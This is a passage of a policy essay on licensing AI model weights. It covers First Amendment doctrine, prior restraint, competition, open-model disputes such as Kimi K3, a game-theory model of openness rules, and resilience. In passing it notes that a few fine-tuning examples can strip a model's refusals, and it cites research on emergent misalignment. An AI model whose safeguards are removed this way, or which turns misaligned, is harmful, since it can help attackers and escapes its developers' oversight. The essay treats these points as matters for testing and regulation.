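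Weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights serve mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against transferring dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code.

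Others think language models differ from ordinary software. Another article in Lawfare argues that these models are made from expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If so, a court would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling reason for a restriction and restrict no more than necessary. The article accepts that some regulation would survive this test.

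*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on two other rights. Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, so a law that limits what a model can tell its users might violate their rights. Companies also have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. Barthold thinks this right protects a developer's choice of training data, safeguards and goals for the model's behaviour.

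Model weights might be protected as speech even though nobody can read them, since the music on a vinyl record is protected and nobody can read its grooves. But a record plays what a musician performed, while the same weights can produce a poem for one user and a working cyberattack for another. The argument that a law regulates a function rather than speech is strong if the law covers only the ability to produce cyberattacks, and much weaker if it also covers opinions. *Certified Safe* includes a limit on biased answers among its example requirements, and this would be harder to defend than a limit on hacking. Officials would have almost no defence if they refused to approve a model because of the political views in its answers.

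Dean Ball, who drafted a federal transparency bill in 2025, would avoid part of the problem by regulating companies. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he says he wants courts to treat frontier AI as protected expression, but doesn't think this would make regulation impossible. For example, a rule requiring a company to protect its weights from theft doesn't stop it from publishing anything. But this approach would help little when the danger comes from publication itself.

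### Prior restraint

If model weights are even partly speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, a government restriction that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because officials can use them to suppress speech before the public can judge it.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint stops a particular message, such as a newspaper article about a secret. Courts presume it is unconstitutional, and the government can justify it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think a law that made AI research secret would face this test. An administrative prior restraint is a general permit system, and courts allow it if the procedure protects applicants. They expect that a licence requirement for releasing models would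 fall into this category, and that courts would uphold it if Congress designed it carefully.

The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that censors must either approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court and prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect it. That court must decide promptly. In a later case about obscene imports, the Supreme Court gave officials 14 days to start proceedings and the lower court 60 days to finish them. A permit law also needs definite standards, so that officials can't refuse an application just because they dislike it.

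Licensing in the strict sense is hard to reconcile with these safeguards. *Certified Safe* puts the burden of proof on the developer, while *Freedman* puts it on the government. A review and appeal under S. 5616 could also take much longer than the periods the Court has accepted for films and books. The proposals that would let officials block a model only with a judge's approval come closer to meeting the safeguards.

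Congress might not have to follow *Freedman* if courts decide that weights aren't speech or that the law regulates only what the weights do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that because it is unclear how courts would rule, any system that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections.

Most of the *Freedman* safeguards would be worth having even if no court required them. Definite standards, deadlines and access to a judge would have addressed many of the complaints about the Anthropic episode. Putting the burden of proof on the government is riskier, because tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. If a court wrongly allows the release of an open-weight model in a close case, the government can't undo it later. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to supply its test results, including results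 from hostile fine-tuning, before the government has to persuade a judge that the model is too dangerous to release. The weights would stay private while the court decides. *Freedman* allows this restraint only briefly, so the government would need to have its evidence ready within days.

### Whether fine-tuning has a stronger claim

Someone who fine-tunes a model may have a better claim to be speaking than the company that trained it, because they might choose or write every example, while no employee of the company has read most of the pretraining text. Barthold's argument about editorial control seems to apply more naturally to a few thousand chosen examples than to a large part of the internet.

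Suppose a church fine-tunes an open-weight model on its sermons so that the model can explain the church's teachings to anyone who asks. The sermons are protected speech, and the church wants the model to express the same beliefs. If the church needed a licence first, an official would have to approve a religious publication. A novelist who trained a model to imitate her own books could make a similar free-speech claim. Neither is likely to have a lawyer who deals with AI regulation, so a licence requirement might stop them from publishing even if officials would have approved both models.

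The claim is much weaker when fine-tuning mainly changes what a model can do for an attacker. Ten examples that strip out a model's refusals convey hardly any ideas. Even if the person who publishes the result means it as a protest against censorship, that doesn't exempt them from laws that have another purpose. In 1968, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, because the government had reasons for the ban unrelated to his message. A court could apply the same reasoning to a law against supplying models that help with cyberattacks.

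The research institute that trained a model on unpublished virology records is an intermediate case. Mark and Scher note that courts protect academic freedom, so the institute would have a strong right to publish an article about its findings. It would have a weaker claim to publish the weights, because other people could use them to design experiments without reading or understanding the institute's work. Regulators would face less legal risk if they restricted only the model.

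Even a law as narrow as Britain's offence of making an AI model to generate child sexual abuse images might not survive a constitutional challenge in the US unchanged. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that appeared to show children but involved no real child. An American version of the offence would be easier to defend if it covered only models trained on photographs of actual abuse or designed to imitate identifiable children.

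A general permit requirement for fine-tuning would burden those, like the church and the novelist, whom the First Amendment is most likely to protect. A law against knowingly supplying a model for a serious crime would be much easier to defend in court.

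## Effects on competition, research and open models

Even a licensing law that survived in court could do economic and scientific damage. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would fail to contain dangerous models and would concentrate power in a few companies.

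### The case against licensing in 2023

Their first argument was about enforcement. Malicious developers could ignore the law, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, it would have to watch ever smaller ones. Training an image classifier to a given standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had needed only 384 chips for 60 days:

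384 × 60 × 24 ≈ 553,000 chip-hours

At $1.44 an hour, the lowest cloud price they quoted, that would cost about $800,000. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling, but training a frontier model is still very expensive. A few years could also be valuable if people used them to prepare.

Their second argument was that only a handful of companies would develop the best models. If thousands of apps relied on one model, a security flaw in it would expose all of them. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, someone it scored poorly might be rejected for every job. These companies would also decide which opinions their chatbots could express. In 2023 these were mostly predictions.

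The two arguments seem to conflict, because an unenforceable law shouldn't restrict competition much. Both could be right if honest start-ups obeyed the law and criminals didn't. That outcome is a bigger danger for rules on fine-tuning than for rules on frontier training, since anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model in private.

### Compliance costs

Much of the cost of getting a licence is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose the tests, documents and lawyers cost $5 million. That is 0.1% of a large company's $5 billion revenue, but 25% of a start-up's $20 million. A licensing delay also hurts the start-up more if it has only one product.

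The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls a capability threshold with such an exemption the right structure, but adds that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone. The exemption is hard to design because basing it on revenue lets a small company release a dangerous model without a licence, while basing it on capability makes the most ambitious start-ups pay the full cost of licensing. A government testing service could reduce that cost without lowering the standard.

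Fortune pointed out to critics of regulation that many industries thrive despite safety rules. But a thriving industry can still have very few firms, as airliner manufacturing does.

There is little data on how licensing would affect competition in AI. The closest evidence comes from China, where hundreds of services remain on the market under a filing system. But the tests China requires are much cheaper than fine-tuning a frontier model to find out how dangerous it could become, so a stricter regime that required such fine-tuning might leave fewer services.

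### Capture of the regulator

A regulator that knows less than the companies it oversees may rely on them for advice and staff, and end up writing rules that suit them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic of seeking this outcome by using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had worried that companies involved in licensing would gain so much influence that they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

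In 2026, Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue violators. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions. Anthropic's record can be interpreted in more than one way, because the stricter rules would have burdened Anthropic itself but could still have benefited it if complying cost its rivals more.

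A self-interested company may propose a sensible rule, so its motives are a poor guide to the rule's merits. It is more useful to ask who would write the tests, who would pay for them and whether a newcomer could pass. Companies can also capture a regulator to keep the rules weak, so the absence of licensing doesn't prove that the regulator is independent of them.

### Access for independent researchers

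Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. Domingues and colleagues, for example, could compare emergent misalignment in eight models because their developers had published the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

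Some safety research doesn't need published weights. Betley and colleagues, for example, discovered emergent misalignment using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But they could run only the experiments that the service allowed, and a company can withdraw such a service at any time.

A licence for releasing frontier models would leave existing open models available, and a law could exempt research from any rules on fine-tuning. Researchers would mainly lose open access to the newest models, which probably need the most scrutiny, and findings from older models might not apply to them. A law could require developers to give outside researchers secure access to the weights of models refused a licence. The researchers would then depend on the developer's cooperation, so the regulator should choose who gets access.

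### Reliance on a few suppliers

Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs in their products and operations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models and would benefit if customers worried about this concentration. The figure excludes models that companies run on their own computers, so it probably overstates how concentrated AI use is overall.

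Market concentration is still a real risk. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026 because of the government's export letter, its customers lost the model for almost three weeks. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. This concentration arose without a licensing law, but licensing could make it worse by reducing the number of open alternatives. Nobody has measured by how much.

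### A mathematical model of openness rules

Firms that fine-tune have a lot at stake, because they build on models they couldn't afford to train. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses game theory to study how openness rules would affect these firms. Under the rules studied, a developer whose model is open enough avoids a cost that other developers pay, much as the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties.

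The game has two players. The "generalist" has already trained a general-purpose model, and the "specialist" fine-tunes it for a particular field. A regulator first announces a threshold of openness, θ, on a scale from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (entirely public), and a penalty, p, for falling below it. The game then has three steps:

1. The players bargain over δ, which sets the generalist's share of the revenue. The more open the model is, the less of this share the generalist can collect.
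2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, ω.
3. The specialist chooses how much to improve it, from its initial performance, α₀, to a final performance, α₁.

Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper, but the specialist then has to pay more of the cost of running the model, c. The generalist gives up subscription revenue in return for lower running costs and a better reputation, ε. The specialist's most profitable choice is:

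α₁ − α₀ = ω × [1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

Suppose δ is 0.5 and c is 0.01. If the model's openness is 0.1, the specialist improves its performance by about 0.027. If its openness is 0.8, the improvement is about 0.357, or 13 times as large.

The generalist will open the model only if the penalty for keeping it closed is at least:

p = θ × [α₀ + α₁(δ − ε − c)]

With everything else fixed, doubling the required openness doubles the necessary penalty. The penalty must also be larger for better models, because their developers can earn more by keeping them closed.

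Qiu and colleagues found that a well-chosen rule can leave both players better off when the original model is weak, because the specialist improves the model so much that the extra revenue makes up for the generalist's costs. When the original model is strong, a rule can still help the specialist, but at the generalist's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, and both players lose money. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

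A legal exemption for open models helps a firm that fine-tunes them only if the original developer finds the exemption worth using. A licence for publishing weights, which Qiu and colleagues didn't study, would add a cost to openness instead of removing one as an exemption does. Judging by their equations, more developers would then keep their models closed, and firms that fine-tune would improve those models less.

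These results are predictions from invented numbers, not estimates based on real companies. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with actual releases and found that more capable models do tend to be less open. But their game has only one developer, and they assume that openness and better performance are generally good. The game can't show whether the economic benefit of opening a model outweighs the danger.

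### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an exception to the pattern of strong models staying closed. The Chinese company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. Competition between developers, which Qiu and colleagues left out, may partly explain the release. Government strategy may also have contributed, since the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on chips.

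US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and considered restricting Chinese models. Moonshot denied the accusation. An open letter then urged Washington to protect open-weight models. Nvidia and Hugging Face were among the first to sign it, and OpenAI and Google joined later. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

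| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No ban, but compulsory tests for capable models, a crackdown on distillation and tighter limits on chips for China | Sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |
| Nvidia | No premature restrictions on open models | Sells chips to companies that train or run models |
| Hugging Face | No premature restrictions on open models | Runs a site that depends on people sharing models |
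| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but wants a national framework and warns about distillation | Sells closed models and has also published open ones |

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower prices, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and let more people find and fix flaws. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face experienced this during the July break-in, when closed models refused to help.

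Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release.

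Amodei also doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He was making a prediction, but he identified an important difference between biology and hacking. The Hugging Face incident supports the letter's argument about hacking but has little bearing on biology.

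The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Those protections would come too late for published weights, which cannot be recalled. Amodei's proposal is better on this point, even though it would suit his company.

His proposal on distillation has less to do with safety. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) calls Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, because the company would gain if the government banned the Chinese competitors it accuses. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, adds that a ban would ruin American firms that fine-tune and host these models. He also argues that if Anthropic's models are so dangerous, the company should be able to secure its own API. This is a fair challenge, though an API can be safer than a public download without being perfectly secure.

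Lambert predicted on 12 July that the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open models within six months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Tests as a condition of market access

Just Security proposes allowing any model onto the American market, including Chinese open-weight ones, if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Officials could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a flaw. China already screens foreign models before letting companies offer them to the public, so it would have trouble objecting to the principle.

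This is licensing in the strict sense. Its advantage over a ban on Chinese models is that it would let safe Chinese models stay on the market and would also keep out dangerous American ones. Accusations of distillation would go to the International Trade Commission, which handles complaints about stolen intellectual property.

The same safety standard would still be harder for open models to meet, because testers would have to fine-tune away the models' refusals before testing them and couldn't count on the developer to monitor users. The extra risk justifies the added difficulty, but critics would be right that open developers would bear more of the burden.

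Like a ban, this proposal wouldn't stop criminals from downloading a model that had failed the tests. Losing American customers might persuade some companies to cooperate. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and Just Security suggests an international testing agency.

### Would strict rules send users abroad?

If American law prevented companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, a French firm that wanted to fine-tune one might download a Chinese model instead. American officials would then have even less influence over what the firm did.

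*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. It cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Mozilla, which supports open models and signed the July letter, found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one at 60% of the price.

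The evidence that regulation would cause people to switch is weaker. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but neither measures the effect of a licensing law. Chinese open models also became popular while the US had no such law, so price and availability can explain much of their success.

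The effect would depend on how many models the law covered. If only the few most dangerous models needed a licence, most users would still have plenty of domestic models to choose from. Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, reported that several Western firms had released open models within about a week. The argument would be much stronger if a broad licence discouraged such releases.

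### What other countries would lose

China may not remain a dependable source of open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through APIs. Foreign customers might therefore be able to use a Chinese model through an API but not download it.

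In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open weights, with implications for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to develop and run AI without relying on foreign suppliers.

An index of government-backed AI projects outside the US and China indicates how many countries could be affected. It lists 50 language-model projects, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of its compilers. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 19 started from an open-weight model, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both, so at least 23 (58%) relied on weights that someone else had published.

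These projects could keep the weights they have, but they would gradually fall behind. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If open releases stopped for a year while closed models kept improving at that rate, the gap would grow to 16.4 months:

2^(16.4/5.5) ≈ 8

The best closed models could then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open ones, compared with 1.7 times now. The 1.7 figure is an estimate from test results. The eightfold figure is a projection for a year later, and assumes that no country steps in with new open models.

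Few countries could train their own models instead. Gomes cites data showing that the US has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Most others would have to rent access from American or Chinese companies, which could raise prices or cut them off.

CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. The new dependency would be milder in one respect, because China couldn't switch off a model that a European hospital had already downloaded, but the hospital would still rely on Chinese developers for the next version.

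### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan now emphasise preparing society for capable AI more than they did before. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation for this purpose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want defences that don't rely on restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and think it must become central.

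A resilient hospital, for instance, would fix software flaws quickly, keep backups offline and be able to treat patients while its computers were down. These measures would protect it better whether an attacker used a licensed model, a stolen one or a fine-tuned copy. Mishcon de Reya compares this approach to cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker already knows the algorithm.

Resilience avoids many of the drawbacks of licensing, because nobody needs permission to publish or fine-tune a model. But it shifts much of the expense from AI developers to hospitals, water companies and everyone else who might be attacked. Building resilience also takes time, which licensing could provide. If an open model would otherwise match today's best closed model at hacking in four to seven months, delaying its release by another six months would roughly double the time available to fix software.

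Six months would help much less against a new virus if Amodei is right that the defences take years to develop. A government that relied on resilience alone would be exposed until vaccines, protective equipment and better detection were ready. The case for licensing is therefore stronger for models that could help create a pandemic than for those that are merely good at finding software flaws.
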